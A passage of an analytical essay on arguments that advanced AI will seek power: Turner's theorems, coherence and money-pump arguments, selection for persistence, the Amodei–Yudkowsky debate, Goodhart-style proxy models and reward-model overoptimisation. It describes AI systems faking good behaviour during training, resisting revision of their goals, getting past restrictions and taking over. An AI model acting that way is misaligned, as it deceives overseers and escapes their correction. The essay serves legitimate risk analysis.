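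The best reply to him is therefore a reason to expect training to favour dangerous goals, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers one. Suppose an agent has a broad goal that its designers wouldn't want, and it knows that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour. It then has a reason to behave well while they are watching. Behaving well earns it high rewards, which reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. When it later notices that training is over, it may seek power more openly.

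If this happened, good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of good values. But the argument assumes an agent that already has the unwanted goal and understands its situation. It is a better explanation of how such a goal could survive training than of how likely the goal is to arise. Thorstad would say that a capable learner with decent training data will usually acquire better values before it gets that far.

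Carlsmith's view falls somewhere between them. He expects strategic planners with bad objectives to tend to seek power by default, but he allows that it may not be very hard to train this tendency out of them if people actively try, an effort that had no counterpart in human evolution. Both possibilities are consistent with all the theorems.

### Turner changes his mind

Turner once drew much stronger conclusions from his results. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He argued that such an agent would very probably resist correction because most goals conflict with ours. He also estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, though he didn't claim to give the full case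 for that figure.

Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. Turner later agreed, and in 2024 he published an essay about the effort he thinks he misdirected.

His change of mind doesn't affect the proofs, but it does bear on the step from "most possible objectives" to "the agent we build", which the dissertation covers only briefly and Thorstad attacks. A reward function determines which policies are optimal, whereas a trained network results from its data, its architecture and the order in which it learned things. We can therefore infer little about the network from what would be optimal for most reward functions, unless we know how a reward function leads to a trained network.

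The work on retargetability answers only half of this criticism. Turner and Tadepalli no longer need the agent to be optimal, so the suboptimality of real systems doesn't refute their argument. But they still have to show that changing the reward function would redirect a trained agent's goals in the way their theorem requires, and for advanced systems they only speculate that it would.

### What the theorems need

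The counting results can apply to agents that optimise imperfectly. They require that an agent's choices respond to its goals, that those goals concern later outcomes, and that keeping power leaves more of those outcomes within reach. A satisficer can meet these conditions, but a powerful machine that shuts down when asked, regardless of its goals, does not.

The objective doesn't have to be permanent either. In the two-door example, the agent's values matter only when it chooses a door, and they could change the next day. Tarsney makes the stronger assumption that agents are certain their utilities will never change.

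To forecast behaviour from any of these theorems, we need an assumption about which goals are likely. Treating every arrangement of values as equally likely makes sense if we know nothing about how an agent got its values. But we know a good deal about how people train AI systems, and we can observe what those systems do. Counting possible goals can't replace that evidence, which could make the forecast more or less worrying.

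## Arguments from coherence and selection: do capable systems become maximisers?

According to *coherence arguments*, an AI system that starts out as an imperfect planner with inconsistent preferences will keep losing things it values because of its inconsistencies, so its designers, or the system itself, will remove them until it behaves like a maximiser with a fixed utility function. On this view, capable systems will end up as perfect optimisers, so it's no objection that today's systems fall short. A separate argument, from *selection*, is that training and markets favour systems that get past obstacles to finish long tasks. Such systems could be dangerous even if they never come close to maximising anything.

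### Paying for what you already had

Omohundro's traveller wastes fuel driving in circles between three cities. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a similar example in which the loss is money. In 1955, a dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, so she pays the dean $20 to swap contracts. She then pays another $20 to swap to an associate professorship at $5,500, which she prefers because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one, so she pays a third $20 and gets her first contract back. She has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

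This is a *money pump*. A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid it. She sees that the second swap would lead to the third, which would leave her with her original contract and $60 less, so she makes the first swap and stops.

But the dean can change his offers. He first asks for $20 to let her keep the full professorship and end the conversation. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate one, and if she refuses that, for the assistant one. She knows she would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant jobs, and she would take the associate one. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson shows that a longer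 series of offers can cost her more than a million dollars, provided that adding a small sum to all her options doesn't change how she ranks them.

An agent whose objective changes can lose in the same way. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a democracy in which one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X. The rover that valued rock samples on odd days and photographs on even days would also waste energy if every switch between drill and camera used some. If coherence arguments work, agents therefore have a reason to keep a *fixed* objective as well as to make consistent choices.

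To get from "don't be a money pump" to "maximise expected utility", we need a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
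- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't involve losing money, so a coherence argument also has to show that an agent that violates any of the four conditions will lose something it values, and that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.

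### Options an agent cannot rank

The argument is much weaker for completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) imagines choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollar bills would make you prefer that pot. But you might still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

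Now suppose you own the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album for both, and since you don't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, you might accept. They then offer you just the egg for the album. You have no preference between those two either, so you might accept again. You have lost a dollar that you could have kept by refusing both trades.

Unlike the dean's candidate, you never have to make a trade that leads to a loss. You could keep the album, and the would-be exploiter would only have swapped one treasure for another. Thornley points out that an agent can always avoid the loss by following a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy would refuse the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar.

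This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because it is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A, so the conflict never arises.

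Gustafsson, however, argues that by the second trade the dollar and the egg are a sunk cost, and only the options still available should guide the choice. He thinks the irrational step was giving them up. This may be right as an account of rationality, but coherence arguments are supposed to predict what machines will do. Designers can easily give a machine a record of the options it has turned down, and a machine that uses this record keeps its dollar, whether or not it is rational to consider sunk costs.

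The gap also affects the arguments for the other conditions, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Thornley traces the problem to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness. Most of the other theorems people cite are not about avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

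In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic called completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system without complete preferences. One candidate is a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. If half the members prefer the egg and half prefer the album, the committee has no preference between them, and adding a dollar to either option won't make the members agree. Such a committee can be competent and rich, and it can't lose the dollar because its members would never all agree to the first trade.

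A better criticism of Thornley's policy is that an agent following it acts more and more as if it had settled its preferences, because it never goes back to anything worse than what it has turned down. This is true even if its internal preferences still have gaps. How quickly it happens depends on which offers the agent gets and in what order.

Preferential gaps could make an agent safer. Suppose an agent has no preference between staying on and shutting down, and would still have none if either option became slightly worse. It then has no preference that would lead it to accept a small loss to protect itself against shutdown, although it might still resist if it chose arbitrarily. A maximiser can avoid such trade-offs only if it values the two outcomes almost exactly equally, and any small change in their values would make it prefer one. Whether training could produce such gaps is a separate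 question, but money-pump arguments give little reason to expect that training would remove them.

### Would advanced systems avoid exploitation?

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is to predict behaviour, so he looks instead at continuity. Suppose an agent is so averse to a terrible outcome that it won't accept any risk of it. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10%, 0.1% or even 0.0001%. Each payment reduces the risk, so the agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. An AI system that gives infinite weight to infinite suffering might behave like this, and Bales sees no reason to assume that developers or competition would prevent it.

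He also doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove every real vulnerability. He uses the term for systems at least roughly as cognitively capable as people. The case for expecting AGI to be unexploitable starts from its development, in which researchers improve their methods, companies drop weaker systems, and AI helps train its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should make systems less exploitable.

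Bales agrees that the effort pushes in this direction but thinks the benefits are smaller than they look. A cycle in a system's preferences does no harm unless someone knows about it and can supply the goods needed to exploit it. Someone who wants to exploit the system also has easier methods. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than other people, and states threaten to use force. These methods also work on a perfectly consistent agent, so a developer might protect a system better by teaching it about finance than by removing cycles from its preferences.

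Removing cycles also has drawbacks. As the complexity results suggest, calculating expected utility over a detailed model of the world takes too much computation, though approximations make this less of an obstacle. Bales describes another drawback, which arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it built a consistent successor that preferred A to C, the successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original system considers worse. So an inconsistent system doesn't automatically have a reason to make its successor consistent.

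His evidence from existing institutions is suggestive. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies have kept majority voting despite fierce competition. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can retrain a model, whereas a company can't retrain its directors to agree.

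Even a system that tries to become more consistent may fail. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to match that of pears. Now it prefers bananas to oranges and likes oranges and pears equally, but its preferences still form a cycle. Grace guesses that repairs usually help more than this, but we can't predict how an agent's repairs will turn out from the argument that it would gain from consistency.

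Bales concludes that exploitation will probably push AGI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, particularly in situations it meets often and where somebody might take advantage of it. A system could therefore be very consistent when it negotiates with people and erratic elsewhere. This would still matter for risk, since we couldn't count on using its inconsistencies to outwit it. But such a system would be far from weighing every action against one fixed objective.

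If the stronger argument succeeded, the weaknesses of present systems would be poor evidence about later ones. A system that drops and adopts goals as circumstances change, like Pollock's rover, might settle into a single objective once it could repair itself well enough. We would have to influence that objective before the system settled into it.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if every advanced system maximised expected utility, we could predict very little from that alone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, and Bales develops the point with an example. Someone swaps an apple and a penny for a banana, the banana and a penny for a carrot, and the carrot and a penny for an apple. She ends up with an apple again and three pence less, so her preferences seem cyclic. But she may have maximised her utility at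 every step, if she valued a banana more than an apple at the time of the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third.

Any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. We can define one that gives a positive value to whatever an agent actually does and zero to everything else. For example, a machine that always shuts down when asked maximises a utility function that rewards shutting down when asked. So we can't infer that a machine will resist shutdown just because it maximises a utility function.

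Shah's point is compatible with Thornley's claim that we can't represent agents with preferential gaps as maximisers, because the two define outcomes differently. Thornley treats the egg as the same outcome however the agent came to have it. Shah's point relies on our freedom to treat "the egg, after turning down the album" as a separate outcome with its own value.

Gustafsson would limit this freedom by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That keeps money pumps useful as tests of rationality. To forecast an AI system's behaviour, though, we need to know which differences the system actually cares about, and its developers may have trained it to care about how it reaches an outcome.

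The prediction therefore has to come from an assumption about what the utility function values. Bales considers a system that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time. More computers would let it win more games, and it never has enough wins, so it has a reason to survive and acquire resources. By contrast, a player who mainly cares about winning the timed game in front of her can also be a flawless maximiser, but, as Grace notes, she shouldn't spend her time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

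Bales suggests that we might learn about likely utility functions by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But once we know a system's likely goals, it may not matter much whether it exactly maximises expected utility.

### What long tasks select for

The argument from selection starts from what people want AI systems to do. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that a system can't carry out a difficult real-world project unless it can handle surprises and get back on course. Soares says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He is describing the system's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend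 apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Suppose a project involves 20 setbacks, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a machine breaking. A system with a 10% chance of failing at each one will finish about 12% of the time, while a system with a 1% chance will finish about 82% of the time. Customers will prefer the second system, and training that rewards finished projects will favour whatever makes a system persistent. This calculation doesn't assume that the system finds the best plan or has a utility function.

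The danger is that people can be obstacles too. A system that has learned to work around a broken machine might also work around a refused permit, unless training has taught it to treat the two differently. A system working on a year-long project needs a goal that lasts the year, but the goal doesn't have to be permanent.

Some early evidence suggests that persistence and adaptability matter for long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple, automatically generated tests of such abilities. Results on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with results on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. The researchers call these results preliminary. The correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes success, since more capable models might do better at everything. The test also doesn't measure whether a system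 keeps pursuing a goal when people want it to stop.

Readers of Soares's post disagreed about how much follows from his definition. One accepted the argument for tasks in which the world keeps interfering with a plan but doubted that it applies to design work. Another pointed out that a language model could suggest ways past each obstacle when asked. If it were connected to the right equipment, it would reliably bring about the outcome and therefore "want" it in Soares's sense. But it would pursue whatever its user asked for next and have no goal beyond the current task.

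One defender of Soares agreed that a system that wants only what it is instructed to want would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting things. This reply keeps the definition but weakens the risk argument, because it allows that a system can want things and still be very safe. Soares's case makes it likely that useful systems will pursue outcomes persistently, but we need a further reason to expect them to pursue outcomes that nobody gave them, or to carry on after somebody withdraws the task.

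### How much goal-directedness pays?

Grace argues that training and markets may favour milder goal-directedness than the kind that makes most goals dangerous. She uses *pseudo-agent* for a system that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. Every real agent, including every person, is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also opens the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by funding research and building a mining empire.

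Some useful systems might be near the thermostat end of this range. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but we shouldn't expect it to invent strange new ways of doing so, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent. Similarly, a system might plan Walmart's strategy and forecast its markets without ever considering how to manipulate everyone's brains, because its developers didn't train that kind of behaviour.

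Buyers also have reasons to avoid extreme goal-directedness. If a near-maximiser does terrible things whenever its goal is slightly wrong, less extreme versions should cause smaller problems of the same kind, and customers will notice. Many employers would rather have someone who follows the rules than someone who advances the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on systems that do most of what users want without side effects bad enough to put them off. She adds that these systems will probably have more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the users.

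This restraint works only if buyers see the side effects early enough to care. A system that behaves well on small jobs and causes harm only on large ones could sell very well. Part of her 2022 scenario is also out of date. She thought demand might be mostly for systems such as GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Since then, developers have worked hard on systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

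Training, markets and coherence may all push systems towards goal-directedness, but her more lasting objection is that we don't know how strongly they do so, or how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. If only a system close to a true maximiser could cause one, the selection argument may be too weak to establish the risk. But if a persistent system with a bad goal is enough, as Carlsmith thinks it may be, selection could produce a dangerous system long before coherence pressure produces a maximiser.

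### Amodei and his critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the conclusion stated in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei takes the risk seriously but rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable.

In the pessimistic argument, as Amodei describes it, developers train a model on many tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them. The model therefore learns either to want power or to reason its way to power whatever the task, and it then treats the real world as one more task. He objects that this assumes models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and work out their means purely from that goal. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models are much more complicated, and that they pick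 up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, or personas, from the human writing they learn from. On this view, later training mostly selects among these personas, and it can also teach a model *how* to carry out its tasks.

He thinks a narrower argument is sound. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours will be focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might rebel because it was trained on many stories about machine rebellions, decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where it wins by defeating everyone else. It might also seek power because it has taken on the character of a villain who enjoys it, without reasoning that power would be useful. In a very capable system that people can't control well, any of these could be catastrophic.

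This argument requires a harmful disposition that lasts long enough to do damage, but it doesn't require a maximiser. Amodei partly accepts the selection argument, since he expects models to stay coherent for longer as they take on longer tasks. His argument is also hard to turn into a probability. Suppose that developers miss 200 strange dispositions in a model, that 10% of them are persistent, and that 1% of those are destructive on a large scale. We should expect 0.2 catastrophic dispositions per model. If only 0.01% of the persistent ones are that destructive, we should expect 0.002. Nobody knows the right numbers, and Amodei claims only that the risk is real.

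Several critics accused him of misrepresenting the pessimists. Yudkowsky replied that he and Soares describe a superintelligence with one goal only because it is easier to explain. He thinks one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way. A reader quoted this reply under Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

Suppose, for example, that an agent values each tonne of paperclips at 2, but only up to 100 tonnes, and each tonne of staples at 1, without limit. If it has 10,000 tonnes of steel, it makes 100 tonnes of paperclips and 9,900 of staples. If it has a million tonnes, it uses 99.99% of the steel for staples. The agent has two goals, but it uses nearly all its steel for the one that is harder to satisfy, and it always wants more steel.

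This answers Amodei's remark about a *single* goal. But the example assumes a maximiser from the start, so it doesn't answer his other claim, that models don't derive everything they do from the value of outcomes. The example also leaves out any penalty for disempowering humanity, though the value of staples has no limit here, so enough steel would outweigh any finite penalty, as in Thorstad's rapid swamping.

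Mowshowitz argues that power helps with complex goals as well as narrow ones, and is especially useful to an agent that isn't yet sure what its goals will be. He thinks even a system guided by virtues or rules would conclude that becoming more powerful is good, though a rule-following system might pursue power only within its rules. That exception could matter a great deal, because a rule against taking power from people would prevent the kind of power-seeking at issue.

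He also expects the psychological complexity of current models to disappear. He sees it as a way of coping with limitations, so he thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and in effect act optimally, as people do when they become expert enough in a narrow field. This is a version of the claim that capable systems become maximisers, so Bales's question about which objective they would maximise applies here too. The comparison with human experts doesn't answer it, because expertise makes someone better at chess without making chess the only thing she cares about.

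Amodei's defenders describe two programming agents. One looks for whatever actions are most likely to get the software written, and notices that taking over the world would help. The other has learned to do the things that produce good code. It might follow the argument for taking over the world and find no fault in it, but it wouldn't act on it. The defenders think current language models are more like the second agent and might stay that way unless developers train them otherwise.

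One objection is that even if a developer builds a capable system of the second kind, somebody else could build a more powerful one of the first kind, perhaps quite easily. This objection moves the selection pressure from training to competition between developers. It also makes the catastrophe depend on somebody choosing to build the more dangerous system and on nobody stopping them.

The two sides therefore disagree about how much we can learn from current systems. If Mowshowitz is right, we can infer little from a model's decent character about what it would do once it was far more capable, and the worst danger comes later, when the model acts almost optimally. If Amodei is right, training a model's character and testing it for strange dispositions address the main problem, but the danger could come earlier. A capable model with preferences as muddled as those of the dean's candidate could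 still do enormous harm if one destructive aim lasted long enough for the model to carry it out.

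## Models of proxy goals: how much optimisation is enough for severe harm?

Grace's pseudo-agents differ in how strongly they pursue a goal. If the goal is a proxy objective, pursuing it a little usually helps the people who chose it, but can hurt them when taken much further. We can therefore ask how much optimisation causes severe harm, rather than whether an agent is a perfect optimiser.

The usual starting point is *Goodhart's law*, which comes from economics and holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), mention a well-known case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which an AI player collected points by going in circles. When people are trying to win the race, a high score is decent evidence of good racing. But a system that searches for anything that raises the score finds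 methods unrelated to racing. The law doesn't specify how hard the system has to search, or how bad the result will be.

### A shared budget with something left out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the idea a mathematical form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several features of the world, and more of any feature is better for them.
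- The features compete for limited resources, so eventually one can grow only if another shrinks.
- The machine's objective increases with some of these features and leaves out at least one.
- The machine keeps moving to states that score higher, and each feature has a minimum below which it can't fall.

Every feature that the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum if the machine's changes converge on some final state. If any resources could still be taken from an omitted feature, the machine could raise its score by moving them, so the state wouldn't be final.

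Suppose the cancer system divides a budget of 100 units between research ($R$) and care for current patients ($C$), starting with 10 for research and 90 for care. Its objective counts only research. The table gives two invented formulas for how well off people are. Losing all care is bad but bearable under the first formula, and bad without limit under the second.

| Research | Care | $\sqrt{R}+\sqrt{C}$ | $\log_2 R+\log_2 C$ |
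|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

The first 40 units that the system moves make people better off, because research was short of money. The next 40 cancel that gain, so at 90 units, when the system has 90% of its highest possible score, people are exactly as well off as at the start. Nearly all the net harm comes from the last tenth of the budget and, under the second formula, most of it comes from the last hundredth.

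How close to perfect an optimiser must be to cause disaster depends on the formula. Suppose hospitals stop functioning once care falls below 20 units. The disaster then arrives at 80% of the highest possible score, and a mediocre optimiser can cause it. If a law that the system can't evade reserves 40 units for care, even a perfect optimiser can't cause the disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, endlessly optimising an incomplete objective makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, the omitted feature has to matter more and more as it runs out.

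The machine in this model doesn't need to work out the final state in advance, since Pollock's endless improver would reach it by making one transfer after another.

Two changes to the model help. The objective can refer to every feature, for example by penalising changes to anything it doesn't otherwise mention, or people can revise the objective as they go. If the operators check the results after every ten units, they can stop the transfers at 50. With revision the objective is no longer fixed, but this works only if the machine allows it, and Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity implies that a planning machine has a reason not to.

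The model also lets resources move freely from one feature to another, which real economies rarely allow. Research, for example, needs healthy staff. If every unit of research requires a quarter of a unit of care, a system that optimises only for research will stop at 80 units and leave 20 for care, because it would lose researchers if it cut care further. This protects people until the system can replace its staff with machines, at which point the results in the table apply again.

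### From severe harm to extinction

Kovarik and his co-authors study a much stronger claim, which they call the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*: virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. They call it weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. To forecast what any real system will do, we would need a *quantitative* version, which would estimate how much optimisation causes an undesirable outcome and how that amount depends on the goal. They take no position on whether even the weak version is true.

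They set out a representative argument for it:

1. Any attempt to specify human values fully will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An agent with a misspecified goal has reason to disrupt its environment, since it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. In the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, because people need their bodies and surroundings to survive. People would also object to the disruption, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
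4. Restrictions on what the agent may do will fail if it is powerful enough. It can act through people or organisations, build copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

The first premise does not require perfect optimisation, and the second can be true of quite a poor planner. The other two depend on how far the agent pursues its objective and how powerful it is. A weaker agent might disrupt its surroundings a little before a restriction stops it. Without the assumption of extreme optimisation, we still have reasons to expect some conflict, but no guarantee that the agent would win.

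Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a mathematical model could settle the matter, and they explain why with an imagined dispute about a rocket. Alice has aimed it at the Moon, and Bob thinks it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A greatly simplified model could still help them, but a model with a stationary Moon couldn't, however accurate it was in other ways, because it would leave out the motion Bob is worried about.

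They apply the same test to the extinction argument. A model in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" can't be used to test whether values are hard to specify, because the labels remove the difficulty. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its world, which rules out virtual conference software with furniture that can't be altered. Some outcomes must represent human extinction, which a crash in a boat-racing game does not. The model must also include at least one way for the agent to get round restrictions. For example, it could contain other agents that respond flexibly, unlike the characters in The Sims, or place every restriction inside the world, where the agent can tamper with it.

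By these standards, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is too simple to test the extinction argument. It represents care as a number, so nobody has to define care, and the machine can't affect the rules that set its objective or the minimum for each feature. The model shows how leaving something out of an objective can do damage, but not whether a real agent could remove the protections that stand in its way.

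Richer models create a different problem, because each feature that makes a model relevant seems to make it harder to solve. For a rigorous proof, Kovarik and colleagues want a model in which an excellent team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for each goal and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker and simple Markov decision processes meet this standard, but the real world doesn't. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

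I think this is persuasive for the weak version, which concerns what happens in the limit. The demand for near-optimal strategies matters less for the quantitative version, because we can learn what limited agents do by building them and watching them. Kovarik and colleagues agree that an environment too complex to solve could still be a useful testbed. But they point out that we shouldn't test the extinction hypothesis itself, and that even indirect evidence typically requires powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one.

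### Bombs and black holes

In 2020, commenters on James Fodor's critical review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, argued about the gap between the limit and real machines. The argument began when Rohin Shah objected to Fodor's treatment of AI, and *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment*, an online reading list, recommends the exchange.

Fodor saw no reason to assume that an advanced AI would have an unchanging reward function. He thought that even an AI that came to dominate humanity might later change its goals, so the bad outcome might not be permanent. He multiplied four rough probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1) to get a risk of 0.05% over the next century, compared with Ord's 10%. Shah replied that if an AI were misaligned enough to subjugate people, the chance that its goals would later drift so that it set them free was below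 1%. As Fodor acknowledged, a later change of goals would not help people who had already died. It would help survivors only if the new goals were better for them.

Shah preferred an argument from Russell's *Human Compatible*. He argued that almost every AI system so far has optimised a specification that people wrote in advance, and that a superintelligent agent that optimised such a specification would have reason to seek power, so people will have to change how they build AI. Richard Ngo, whose criticism of optimal policies Turner came to accept, mostly agreed with Shah about the risk but disliked this argument for it.

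Ngo granted that perfect optimisers are pathological but said that nothing we train will come anywhere near perfect optimisation. He compared Shah's argument to a warning against building bigger bombs because a large enough one would collapse into a black hole and destroy the Earth. Black holes aren't why bombs are dangerous, even if the warning is true. Shah replied that he would make all the same claims about optimisation significantly better than human. He added that if he knew some bomb would form a black hole, but not what size it had to be, he would count that as a good reason to stop building bigger ones.

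Ngo is right that a claim about the limit can't support a forecast by itself. Suppose the probability of catastrophe after an amount $x$ of optimisation is $x/(x+10)$. At $x = 1{,}000$, catastrophe is 99% likely. If the probability is instead $x/(x+10^{30})$, it is about one in $10^{27}$ at $x = 1{,}000$. Both formulas approach certainty as $x$ grows, so the weak version of the extinction law is consistent with both. Shah's substitution of "significantly better than human" therefore needs its own defence, and not knowing where the threshold lies isn't evidence that it is close.

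The bomb comparison also has a weakness. A black hole forms by a different process from an ordinary explosion, but in the budget example the process is the same throughout. The machine moves money from care to research at 20 units, at 80 and at 99.9, and how soon people suffer depends on how much care they need. In such cases, the limit exaggerates a danger that is already present at lower levels. Ngo's comparison fits better when the harm requires an idea that a weaker system never produces.

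Ngo gave the example of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. It already beats people at optimisation in one sense, since nobody could write down a good network by hand. But if we used a vastly better version of it to train a network on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled pictures, the network would memorise the pictures long before it became a malicious superintelligence. It couldn't learn from the pictures that it could tamper with its own score. Ngo argued that a dangerous agent would also need a lot of information about the world, and perhaps a lot of interaction with it.

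Shah then explained that by optimisation he had meant something closer to intelligence, which he understood as how much better than people a system is at pursuing goals, whether that ability comes from training or from planning inside the trained system. So they had been talking about different things, since a powerful training procedure can produce a harmless picture classifier, and Shah's claim was about the abilities of the trained system. Ngo could still reply that ability doesn't determine what the system aims at, and he thought the danger lay mainly in goals that training instils by accident.

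Developers now train language models on an enormous amount of writing about the world, and then on long tasks with tools, which provides what CIFAR lacked in Ngo's example. That removes one source of reassurance, but we can't infer from it which goals the models acquire.

### Pushing a language model against a learned reward

Since nobody can write a formula for a good answer, developers often train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is a proxy objective, and researchers can optimise for it as strongly as they like, which makes it convenient for measuring Goodhart's law.

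In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, because asking people about every answer would be very expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As they optimised harder, the language model's score from the small reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose, levelled off and then fell.

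One way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the change in the large model's score:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - 1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

$d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain is gone at $d = 4$, but reaching that point would require choosing from about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, follows a different formula and can move the model much further from its starting point.

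Those results describe a gradual loss of text quality, which isn't catastrophic. Severe harm could come more suddenly if the reward model has a rare blind spot. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a disaster with a true value of −10, but the reward model scores it at +10. The model scores all other answers correctly, and their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

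| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing a disaster | Average predicted reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | −4.9 |

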